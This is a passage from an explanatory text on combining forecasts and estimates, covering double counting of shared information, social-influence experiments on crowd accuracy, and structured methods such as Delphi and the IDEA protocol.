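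¼ × Ines's measurement + ¼ × Marek's measurement + ½ × the published measurement.

If two people each average their own measurement with the same published one, the mean of their reports gives the published measurement a weight of 1/2 instead of the optimal 1/3. When the three measurements have independent errors with variance 1, the error variance of that mean is 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 0.375, whereas equal weights would give 3 × 1/9 = 0.333. The loss of accuracy is small for two people but grows with the number of people, because each new report includes the published measurement again.

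| People, each with one private and one shared measurement | Error variance of the mean report | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.010 |

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, proved that the mean of stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings is an inefficient summary. They found that the mean becomes more precise when a positive multiple of its latest change is added to it. Averaging does little harm if the forecasters share nearly all their information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) gives the example of people guessing the weight of an ox they can all see.

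Ines can correct the double counting if she knows how Marek formed his report. She has read the published measurement, so she can subtract it and recover his private measurement. If they average their reports instead, both end up at the existing mean, which has an error variance of 0.375.

Posting in sequence can do more damage. Suppose contributors arrive one at a time, each with one independent measurement, and average it with every figure already posted as though those figures were independent. The first person's measurement then gets half the weight in the second figure and in every later one, because all the earlier posts contain it. However many people join, the error variance of their posts never falls below a quarter of the first measurement's. Hiding the earlier figures prevents this, and a platform for company-earnings estimates eventually hid them.

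An organiser can also ask people to predict one another's reports, as in pivoting, and use the gap found by subtracting the mean prediction from the mean report. In the measurement example, the ideal correction adds two-thirds of this gap to the mean report when there are two people, and approaches twice the gap as the crowd grows. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes adding twice the gap if the organiser does not know how the crowd's information is divided.

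An organiser can sometimes recover the right answer from people's reports by asking one extra question. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, consider a quantity that is the sum of several independent numbers, each zero on average. Suppose three people all see one of these numbers, 5, and each also sees a private one: 4, −1 or 2. They report their totals, 9, 4 and 7. The organiser asks the first person to predict the second's report and gets the answer 5, because the second person's private number is zero on average. Subtracting 5 from each report gives the private numbers, and adding these to the shared 5 gives the right answer, 10. The method depends on the first person knowing what kind of information the second has.

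### Repeated averaging and stubborn members

The statistician Morris DeGroot modeled much simpler contributors. In each round, everyone replaces their figure with a weighted average of the figures they can see, using the same weights every time.

Suppose Ines, Marek and Ruth make blind estimates of 2%, 10% and 60%, which average 24%. A site then shows them the current mean in each round. If Ines moves a tenth of the way towards it each time and the others move halfway, they converge on 11.4%. If Ruth is the one who moves only a tenth of the way, they converge on 44.6%. Nobody has learned anything about fusion in either case. Someone who moves at a fifth of the others' rate gets five times as much weight in the final figure as each of them. That helps if stubborn people tend to be better informed, and laboratory experiments have tested how this kind of influence affects accuracy.

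Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that a large society of people who repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the society grows. They assume that people's initial opinions are independent and correct on average, so the theorem does not apply when everyone shares the same mistake.

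A well-connected moderator is enough to break the condition. If each of 1,000 members gives equal weight to their own figure and the moderator's, and the moderator gives equal weight to everybody's, including the moderator's own, the moderator's first guess has about a third of the influence on the final consensus. Adding members barely changes that share. A small group that everybody eventually listens to causes the same problem. Golub and Jackson also find no general relation between how fast a society reaches consensus and whether the consensus is right.

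### Showing agreements and hiding disagreements

Contributors with a reputation to protect have another reason not to revise their estimates. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models two experts, A and B, who each know whether their own ability is high or low.

1. Each expert receives private evidence on whether an event will happen and files a first report, yes or no.
2. Each receives a second piece of private evidence. The platform may now show B what A first reported, but A learns nothing about B.
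3. Both file final reports. A client who can see all four reports decides which answer to act on.
4. The truth comes out, and the market pays each expert according to how likely their record makes it that they have high ability.

The client sees everything in the end, so the platform controls only what B knows while she is revising.

In Lukyanov's illustration, 40% of experts have high ability. Their first piece of evidence is right 82.5% of the time and their second 95%. For low-ability experts, the figures are 55% and 62.5%. When a low-ability B's two pieces of evidence conflict, the second is right 58% of the time, so she ought to follow it. But high-ability experts' two pieces of evidence agree much more often, so giving the same answer twice makes her look able. She sticks to her first answer 22% of the time if she has no news of A, and 54% of the time if she learns that A agreed with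 her.

A's agreement makes B's first answer more likely to be right, with a probability of about 59% even after B receives conflicting evidence. Repeating that answer is a pure case of herding, which can be sensible for B but still hurt the client, who already has A's report and needed B's new evidence.

If the platform instead shows B a random 71% of agreements and never shows her a disagreement, seeing nothing is evidence against her first answer. Across all cases where she sees nothing, A disagreed about 74% of the time, compared with 45% if the platform never shows anything. For a low-ability B with conflicting evidence, seeing nothing lowers the chance that her first answer was right from 42% to 34%, which is just low enough that she always revises.

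Showing more than 71% of agreements doesn't help, because B already revises after silence, and each additional agreement she sees gives her a reason not to revise. If the platform showed every agreement, she would know that silence meant disagreement, which is equivalent to full disclosure. Showing disagreements as well would make silence a weaker sign of disagreement. Lukyanov proves that, with these accuracy figures and if 37.5% to 40% of experts have high ability, the client makes the most correct decisions when the platform shows just enough agreements to make B revise after silence, and no disagreements. The result also holds for values close to those in the illustration.

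In the illustration, the client is right 77.8% of the time under complete secrecy, 78.9% under full disclosure and 79.2% under the selective rule. The gain over full disclosure is small, at about three more correct decisions per thousand, or about $30 a case if each error costs $10,000. When there are two colleagues, the platform can confirm B's answer only if both agree with her, so it doesn't need a lottery. Lukyanov proves that this rule beats both secrecy and full disclosure for the same range of experts.

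These proofs assume that experts report their first evidence honestly and that able experts follow their new evidence. Lukyanov shows that this behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by departing from it alone. There are other equilibria in which both experts answer at random, or both always repeat their first answer, and in these the feedback rule makes no difference. The model also assumes that the experts' evidence is independent given their abilities and the truth, and that the platform keeps to its announced rule. The reports are yes or no, so a site that scores probabilities would need a new analysis of its incentives.

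Complete secrecy can do better than the selective rule when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose that missing a real event is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The client then acts unless both experts say no twice. If A and B both start with no, a low-ability B with conflicting evidence says no again 38% of the time under the selective rule and 22% under secrecy. The client therefore sees four noes more often under the selective rule, including when the event is coming. Lukyanov proves that secrecy beats the selective rule in this case, but leaves open whether some other rule would beat both.

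Secrecy also works best if experts care only about being right. A low-ability B then follows her better second piece of evidence unprompted, and learning that A agreed with her only leads her to ignore that evidence. With the illustrative figures, secrecy produces about 16 more correct decisions per thousand than the selective rule and 22 more than full disclosure. The selective rule still does best if experts who care about reputation also get a modest bonus for accuracy, worth up to a tenth of the highest possible payment for reputation.

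## Laboratory experiments on showing people other people's numbers

In the models above, showing people each other's figures helps or hurts depending on who revises and by how much. Experimenters have tested this by asking people factual questions, showing them what others answered and asking again. Individuals' answers usually improve. For about a decade researchers disagreed over whether the group's aggregate improves too, partly because they showed people different information and measured the group's answer in different ways.

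### Five guesses about Switzerland

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, five times each in a row. On two questions the students saw nothing of the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. The researchers varied which questions came with which information. They paid students for each answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers and nothing for agreeing with the group.

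The students' first answers were lopsided. Most people guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, as these three questions show.

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Murders registered in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults registered in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

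A few huge guesses dominated the arithmetic mean, which was closer to the truth than individual first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean as the group's answer. The geometric mean was closer in 77.1% of cases when distance from the truth was measured on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers named three effects of seeing other people's figures. In one, the *social influence effect*, the estimates became much less diverse but the group's error did not fall significantly. When students saw no one else's figures, neither the diversity of the estimates nor the group's error changed much.

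The *range reduction effect* concerns where the truth falls among the estimates. To measure it, researchers count how many of a group's twelve answers lie on each side of the truth and take the smaller number. That number is 6 if the truth is in the middle and 0 if all the answers are too low or all are too high. It was about one lower in groups that saw others' figures, so anyone using the group's range to locate the truth would have had to include one more person's answer at each end.

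Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers. Their certainty rose significantly more when they had seen other people's answers (the *confidence effect*), although the group was no more accurate.

### What the group lost and its members gained

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the individual students had become more accurate on average. This follows from the error identity when the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same. Some of the extra confidence was therefore justified.

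Other experimenters have also found that individuals become more accurate after seeing other people's estimates, mostly after the first look. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions on a scale from 0 to 100. Their median error was 11.9 before they saw the others' estimates, 10.0 after one look and 9.8 after two.

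In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) agreed that individual errors had fallen but said their concern was the group. An outsider who consults several confident experts who disagree is likely to assume the truth lies somewhere between their views. That assumption is less safe if the experts have already seen one another's figures. Rauhut and colleagues call the result "collective tunnel vision".

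Farrell's point matters to people who want to improve their own estimates, while the reply matters to anyone seeking a range from a panel. A platform can serve both if it records each person's estimate before showing them other people's, because it then has the original range as well as the revised figures. Even these blind estimates may reflect social pressure. In Zurich, students' first answers were closer together when they knew that others would see them, mainly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest people may feel uneasy about publishing an outlying figure.

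In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) used a simulation to argue that influence is neither good nor bad in itself. (Schweitzer had also worked on the original experiment.) They simulated 100 people, each drawn partly towards the group's current mean and partly back towards their own first answer. The simulated people learn nothing about the truth, but the group's typical answer still moves if their first answers are lopsided.

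Suppose three people estimate a quantity as 10, 100 and 1,000. The mean is 370 and the geometric mean is 100. After seeing the mean, each person moves halfway towards it, to 190, 235 and 685. The mean is still 370, but the geometric mean has risen to 313 and the median from 100 to 235. The group's typical answer is now much better if the true value is 300, but much worse if it is 110.

In the simulation, influence helps groups that start far too low. A little influence also helps groups that start slightly too low, but strong influence may make them overshoot. Any amount makes groups that start too high less accurate. The Zurich groups typically started too low, with a geometric mean below the truth on all six questions, and Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. Mavrodiev and colleagues nevertheless say that the error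 in that experiment rose.

### When accurate people hold firm

The simulated people are all equally stubborn, so their mean stays where it started. If accurate people are more stubborn than inaccurate ones, the mean should move towards the truth. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested this with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated, for example, how many sweets were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd were wearing hats. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise.

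The researchers ran 13 groups of 40 in which each member saw the average answer of four others. They call this a *decentralised* network because everyone has the same number of connections. In 13 *centralised* groups, they connected one randomly chosen person to the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Members of eight control groups saw no one else's answers.

In the decentralised groups, the spread of answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. The mean improved in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3%, and neither the mean nor the median changed significantly.

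Here is how stubbornness can improve a mean. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 90, 95 and 160, which average 115.

- If all three move 40% of the way to the mean, they end at 100, 103 and 142, and the mean is still 115.
- If the two accurate people move only 20% of the way and the third moves 60%, they end at 95, 99 and 133, and the mean improves to 109.
- If the accurate people move 60% and the third only 20%, the mean worsens to 121.

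Becker (2018), in a dissertation also called *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that people with larger errors made larger revisions. The correlation was 0.41, partly because people who are far from the truth are usually also far from their neighbours' estimates, so they have further to move. After Becker controlled for this distance, the correlation was 0.25. The more strongly a group showed this pattern on a question, the more its mean improved.

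More accurate people give their own answers only slightly more weight when they revise. On counting tasks, Becker's fitted line implies that someone who is exactly right gives their own answer 74% of the weight, while someone who is wrong by a factor of 2.7 gives it 69%. The group's accuracy also improved much less than its members' did, by 0.07 standard deviations compared with 0.23. Becker uses simulations based on Lorenz and colleagues' published data to argue that they had too little data to detect an improvement of this size.

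In the centralised groups, estimates moved towards the central person's first answer, so the groups did not reliably improve. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when this pulled the mean towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the mean away. Participants saw the same screen in both kinds of network, so they couldn't tell that the figure came from one person, and they might have given it less weight if they had known. The organisers could not have picked a reliably accurate person for the centre, because accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages.

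### Answering one after another

In the experiments so far, everyone answered alone first, but on many websites people see the crowd's current answer before giving their own. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tested several such displays with 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from dog breeds to the Academy Awards. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people, who were randomly assigned to see nothing, the three latest answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the consensus so far. The consensus was the median for numerical questions and a list of the most popular answers for multiple-choice questions.

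In the table, "rank" is the average percentage of people in the no-information condition whom the crowd beat on a question. Higher ranks and lower errors are better.

| What people saw | Numerical questions: rank | Numerical questions: average relative error | Multiple choice: share the crowd got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 72% |
| Three latest answers | 69 | 0.17 | 72% |
| Three confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 71% |
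| Consensus so far | 63 | 0.19 | 67% |

The crowd answered about 30 fewer of the 600 multiple-choice questions correctly when participants were shown the consensus. The harm on numerical questions is less certain. Simoiu and colleagues emphasise the average rank, which was significantly lower when the consensus was shown, but the average relative error was also lower, which suggests an improvement. The two measures may disagree because a few questions with enormous errors can dominate the average error, whereas every question counts equally in the average rank.

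The damage came from inaccurate early answers. The first three people to answer each question weren't shown anyone else's answers, so their accuracy depended on luck. When they did badly, crowds that saw the consensus never recovered, but crowds that saw the three latest or most confident answers did.

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020) studied the same problem with two-option questions, such as whether the French Revolution began in 1776 or 1789. People answered in turn, and in some groups they could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option. On the 25 questions that most people answer correctly on their own, the majority was right in 160 of 200 cases when people could see earlier votes and in 179 of 200 when they could not. Yet seeing earlier votes made individual answers more accurate.

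A small calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose eleven people each have a 65% chance of being right on their own. If they vote independently, the majority is right 85% of the time. If the first three vote independently and the other eight copy whichever answer is ahead, the majority is right only 72% of the time, because the first three votes decide the result. But the eight copiers are right 72% of the time instead of 65%, so the average person's accuracy rises to 70%.

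Longer sequences did not always help. In an online experiment with groups of 100, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared. On hard questions, an early wrong majority was still in place after 100 people had answered, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, EUI.

Copying can also help a group on questions that most people get wrong on their own. A large independent crowd is almost certain to get these wrong, so the group's best chance is that the early votes happen to be correct and others copy them. In the groups of 100, the majority was right on 9% of such questions when people voted independently and on 30% when they saw earlier votes. An organiser who does not know the answers cannot tell which questions these are, so it is safer to collect everyone's blind estimate first. Frey and van de Rijt cite recent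 experiments in which majorities became more accurate when people voted independently and then had a chance to revise.

### Why the results differ

The order of answering explains why a running consensus can do harm when a simultaneous exchange does not. When everyone in a group starts with a blind estimate, the effect of sharing the estimates depends heavily on how they are distributed. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* tested whether first answers fitted a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. The test did not rule this out for 84% of 32 questions.

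In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz, Becker and their colleagues. Groups did better with equal influence when a bell curve fitted their first answers better than a log-normal curve, but giving a few people extra influence helped when the log-normal curve fitted better. This contradicts Centola's simpler view, in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), that centralisation is the key network property governing crowd accuracy.

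Giving a random member extra weight can improve a group's estimate most of the time without reducing its average error. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people say 100 and one says 10,000, so the mean is 1,090. One person chosen at random then gets a third of the total weight, and the rest is split equally among all ten. Nine times out of ten, this lowers the group's answer to 760, which is closer to the truth. One time in ten, it raises the answer to 4,060, so the average error stays at 990. Almaatouq and colleagues present a theory based on how often a group improves, and they acknowledge that other measures can give different results.

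Their reanalysis also rests on the assumption that any conversation makes influence less equal than when blind estimates are averaged. They therefore count it as evidence for unequal influence when a decentralised group improves on a question with lopsided estimates. This is a weak reason to give one moderator more influence, because taking the median also limits the effect of wild guesses.

How people revise their estimates also depends on which figure they are shown. If a site showed Ines, Marek and Ruth the mean of their blind estimates on fusion power, 24%, and each moved halfway towards it, they would post 13%, 17% and 42%. Their median would rise from 10% to 17%. If the site showed them the median instead, they would post 6%, 10% and 35%, and the median would not change. Displaying the mean also tempts people to manipulate it. Lorenz and colleagues had to discard several absurdly large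 answers from students who apparently were testing how far they could push the group's average.

Some experimenters have made accurate people more visible. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes a guessing experiment in which showing people random earlier guesses made the crowd less accurate, but showing them the best guess so far restored its accuracy. An organiser can do this only if they already know the answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes a method that works without knowing the answer, using people's resistance to others' figures as a clue to who is well informed.

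### From trivia to disputed forecasts

Refusing to revise an estimate may be a weaker sign of knowledge when the question is a disputed forecast than when it is the number of sweets in a jar. The participants in these experiments were anonymous and had no reason to defend a guess about sweets. Someone who has argued in public for years that fusion is close may refuse to revise their estimate for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If the least accurate people are the most stubborn, as in the third case above, exchanging figures will move the mean away from the truth.

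Trivia tasks may also understate the value of showing who has a good record. Accuracy on one of Becker's questions barely predicted accuracy on another, but Simoiu and colleagues found that this varies by subject. Some people were consistently good at estimating countries' populations, whereas few were consistently good at guessing retail prices. A platform that has identified its superforecasters could therefore have good reason to feature them, since their records may reflect more than luck.

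Few of these experiments asked for forecasts. Simoiu and colleagues did so for only a handful of their 50 topics, and they report the effects of social influence for all topics combined. The form of the answer also matters. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) summarizes the usual advice as collecting independent estimates and then letting everyone take an equal part in discussion, but it questions how far results from numerical estimates apply to yes-or-no choices.

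Becker's participants also had less time than forecasters usually do. They had one minute for each answer and finished within about a quarter of an hour, so almost any change between rounds came from second thoughts or from other people's figures. Forecasters who revise over months also respond to news, and they may have private evidence, which people guessing the number of sweets in a jar do not. Another person's figure can therefore be more informative in a forecast than in a trivia game.

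Finally, everyone looking at a photograph of a jar answers the same question, whereas Ruth and Ines at first read the fusion question differently. If Ines had seen only Ruth's number, she might have raised her own estimate because of a difference in definitions.

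## Experiments on exchanging reasons between rounds

Most participants in the experiments above saw other people's numbers but not their reasons. The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, can pass on both. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons, and asks the same questions again. After the last round, the organiser takes a statistic, usually the median, as the group's answer, so participants don't have to reach agreement.

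The designers wanted anonymity to stop dominant people from swaying the group, and the controlled summary to filter out talk that was more about personal interests than the question.

### What feedback did at RAND

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments in which students, mostly from UCLA, answered almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After each round the students saw the median and the *quartiles*, the two values that bound the middle half of the answers. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and didn't change on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements.

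Two smaller tests checked whether students would have improved anyway by thinking again. Each used 20 questions and gave no feedback before the second answer. When the students waited a day, nine medians improved and nine got worse. When they waited half an hour, four improved and seven got worse. The half-hour group then saw the medians and quartiles and answered a third time. After that, nine medians improved and five got worse.

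In the fusion example, the median stayed at 10% when everyone moved halfway towards it. A median can move only if the middle person changes their answer or someone else's answer crosses it. So convergence alone can't explain the 89 improvements.

Dalkey found that students who kept their first answers had been more accurate than those who changed them. Becker and colleagues later found the same pattern online. Students also changed their answers more if their first answer was far from the truth, even when it was no further from the median than other students' answers. Dalkey compared this to two forces, a strong pull from the median and a weaker one from the true answer, but could not explain how the feedback led students to use knowledge they had not used before.

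Because of the strong pull, the spread of answers shrank by more than the group's error did, so a given spread went with a larger error in the second round than in the first. Anyone who took the new agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been too confident. When the group's first answer was already very close to the truth, revision tended to make it worse.

One experiment tested whether exchanging reasons improves answers. Students whose second answer fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers wrote down why, and everyone in their group read a summary of these reasons before answering a third time. Students who read the reasons improved no more than a control group that saw only numbers. In an earlier experiment where participants also exchanged reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards, but there was no control group without reasons.

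An experiment with twenty questions and one pair of groups could easily miss a modest benefit. The students also had little to tell one another, since few of them can have known any reliable facts about telephones in Africa. Dalkey pointed out that participants in the experiments received only one another's opinions, and thought that factual information might have a different effect.

Dalkey also compared anonymous feedback with conversation, and the results slightly favoured feedback. In one experiment, the median after written rounds was more accurate than the consensus of a face-to-face group on 13 of 20 questions and less accurate on seven, a difference that chance could produce. In another, 23 people saw the medians and quartiles, which improved the group's median on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then talked in groups of two or three, after which nine medians improved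 and eight got worse.

Dalkey cites a more striking result by Campbell, whose graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two. When the Delphi groups then met to agree on figures, they made seven of nine forecasts worse. The other groups improved six of nine by meeting, perhaps because their initial forecasts were worse.

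### Sackman's attack

Delphi spread quickly to companies and governments, which mostly used it for long-range questions whose answers nobody could check. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), another RAND report, drew on about 150 of these studies. Sackman's complaints included vague questions, loose definitions of "expert", snap judgments on complex issues and "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The most serious was that researchers seldom tested the forecasts against outcomes. Sackman urged institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

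Sackman conceded that his report did not prove most Delphi results wrong. Dalkey's experiments partly meet the demand for outside checks, because they used almanac questions with known answers. But they also support the complaint about suggestion, because the students moved their estimates more strongly towards the median than towards the correct answer.

Anonymity does not remove all social pressure. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists may take a colleague's stated confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. At RAND, the students who rated themselves most competent on a question were no more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. The group's average self-rating was more useful, because the group was more accurate on questions where that average was higher.

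### Statistics or reasons

Later experiments found more benefit in exchanging reasons. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) summarise several in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. In a 1974 experiment, Best found that a Delphi group given statistics and reasons was more accurate than one given statistics alone. Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that people improved more with either kind of feedback than with none. In a 1999 literature review, Rowe and Wright had concluded that Delphi groups usually did better than both independent individuals and ordinary discussion groups.

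In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received statistics, but when they did change them, the changes were more often improvements. If this holds generally, an organiser who measures success by convergence will wrongly choose statistics over reasons.

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger test, which Rowe and Wright also worked on. The researchers asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. Each person answered, gave a reason and stated their confidence. They then read between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, collected beforehand from other people, and could revise their own. In every case, two-thirds of the answers they read disagreed with theirs.

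Even so, people changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. The changes for the better roughly balanced the changes for the worse, so accuracy did not improve overall. Neither showing three different arguments for each side instead of one nor showing more answers reliably affected accuracy. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often.

This design is unusually good at separating the effect of reasons from the effect of following the majority. In an ordinary group, the majority is often right, so people can improve just by following it. Here, participants who were right saw a majority for the wrong answer, and those who were wrong saw a majority for the right one, so following the majority was not a reliable way to improve.

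Despite the null result, there is a small sign that people could tell good arguments from bad. Most people were right at first on eight of the ten questions, and opinion was about evenly split on the other two. If 65 of every 100 answers were right at first and five changed in each direction, then 14% of the wrong answers changed but only 8% of the right ones. Better reasons may have caused the difference, or people who were wrong may have been less sure of their answers. The measure of accuracy also ignored changes in confidence, so somebody who went from 90% to 55% confidence in a wrong answer was counted as not having changed.

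### Doing without rounds

Waiting for everyone to finish a round is slow. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that each expert would soon have a console linked to a computer that calculated the group's answer and sent it back. *Real-time Delphi*, which Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease introduced in 2006, works much like this over the internet. Participants log in when they like, see the current median and other people's reasons, and change their answers as often as they want until the exercise closes.

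Real-time Delphi saves weeks, but it again lets earlier answers influence later ones unless organisers first collect a blind estimate from each participant. Even then, organisers find it harder than with rounds to tell what made somebody revise, because participants see different comments at different times.

### The IDEA protocol

The *IDEA protocol* keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets experts talk to each other between them. Its name stands for its four steps.

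1. **Investigate.** Experts study the question and the background material, then answer privately.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everybody's answers, and the experts compare their evidence, their reasoning and their readings of the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second answer, again in private.
4. **Aggregate.** Analysts combine the second answers with a formula, using either equal weights or weights based on accuracy, such as Cooke's.

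When estimating a quantity, experts give a four-part answer. Asked when a fusion plant will first supply a public grid, an expert would give the earliest plausible year, the latest plausible year, a best guess, and the chance that the true year falls between the earliest and latest. The extremes come first so that experts consider how things might turn out differently before settling on a best guess.

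Because experts choose their own level of confidence, analysts have to convert the ranges to the same level. Suppose Marek gives a low of 2034, a high of 2052 and a best guess of 2040, and is 60% confident in the range. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 2032 to 2056. This method is a convention, and the result may be well off if Marek's uncertainty has a long tail.

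For the probability of a single event, IDEA asks for only a lower bound, an upper bound and a best guess. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) acknowledge in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that it is unclear what these bounds mean. They recommend asking for them anyway, to make experts think about how they could be wrong, and then using only the best guess. They think it is sensible to believe that this helps, but say the belief has not been tested enough.

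In SHELF, a facilitator helps experts build a joint distribution and asks them to agree on it. Experts in IDEA are not asked to agree, so anyone who finds the discussion unconvincing can keep their figure, and the decision-maker can see that disagreement remains. The second private answer also lets researchers measure whether each expert improved, which they can't do with only a consensus figure.

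Discussion makes experts' errors less independent, which can weaken the aggregate, but Hanea and colleagues think it usually improves group judgments. In several IDEA data sets, experts stayed close to their first answers unless they heard good reasons to change them. The evidence is thin, however. The researchers know of no comparison of IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method with enough participants to rank them, and the one test of SHELF's accuracy they cite involved three experts.

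IDEA's main forecasting test used questions about world politics. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the protocol did well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market. Weighting experts by their past accuracy improved its performance further. Some of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect important effects. They credit discussion with removing ambiguity from the wording of questions and spreading knowledge around the group.

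The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses IDEA to judge whether published research findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the study. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle and colleagues describe a test in which five groups of five people assessed 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences. The participants classified 21 of the 25 (84%) correctly. With so few findings, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. People who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate, but they may have been better judges to begin with, so this doesn't establish that the discussion improved their accuracy.

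### Ninety seconds of chat

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron suspected that Lorenz and colleagues had found no benefit for the group because their students in Zurich saw numbers without reasons. They gave students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building and the population of London. About 90 students answered each question twice on their own. About 190 others answered alone, then saw the first answers and confidence ratings of everyone in their group of eight to ten, chatted online for 90 seconds and answered again.

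The students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any of the 16 questions. Those who chatted improved significantly on 12, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or for the group's. In the group-pay condition, the typical error on the height of the tallest building fell from 2,093 feet to 948. These tests compare the errors of individual answers, so they don't show how much the groups' medians improved.

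The chat page displayed numbers as well as reasons, and a simple model suggests that the numbers did much of the work. It predicts each second answer as

(c / n) × own first answer + ((n − c) / n) × group median,

where n is the size of the group and c is how many members the person expects to do worse than they will. Someone in a group of ten who expects to beat four others keeps 40% of their own answer. If they first said 30 and the median was 50, the model predicts 42. Its predictions were significantly more accurate than the students' first answers on 15 of the 16 questions, although it contains nothing about what anyone wrote in the chat.

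Gürçay and colleagues also had three people classify every line of chat. Groups did better when members stated more estimates and changed them more often, and worse when members asked for information or searched for an expert, probably because they did this when they knew little. How often people offered information that others might lack did not significantly predict the group's accuracy. This is weak evidence that sharing such information doesn't help, because all the categories together explained about 3% of the variation and the three people agreed only moderately on how to classify the lines.

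As in the RAND experiments, the people with the best first answers usually changed their answers least. However, the groups' second answers did not reliably beat the best member's first answer on any of the questions. A group would have done better to copy its best member, if it could have recognised who that was.

Longer discussions in smaller groups have produced gains that averaging cannot explain. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 5,180 people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions alone, agreed on answers in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

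If each group had averaged its members' first answers, combining four groups would have given roughly the crowd's average with more random error. The groups must have done something else, such as working out an answer together, following the member with the best argument or dropping absurd figures. Dezecache and colleagues later reported a similar advantage for small groups on forecasts, in *Democratic forecast* (2022). Both results contrast with Dalkey's conclusion that discussion makes a group's estimates worse more often than better, possibly because Navajas and colleagues averaged across several separate conversations, so one group's mistake could cancel another's.

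### Letting arguments limit the revision

On most platforms, a contributor can accept every argument for a lower figure and still post a higher one. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) proposes software that would prevent this. The paper's running example is whether organisers will cancel or postpone the 2020 Tokyo Olympics.

One participant proposes a figure, say 75%, and may cite evidence such as a poll in which most of the Japanese public want the event cancelled. Others add arguments for raising or lowering the figure, for example that it should be lower because the organisers will ignore public opinion. Participants then add points for or against these arguments and vote on each point on a scale from 0 to 1.

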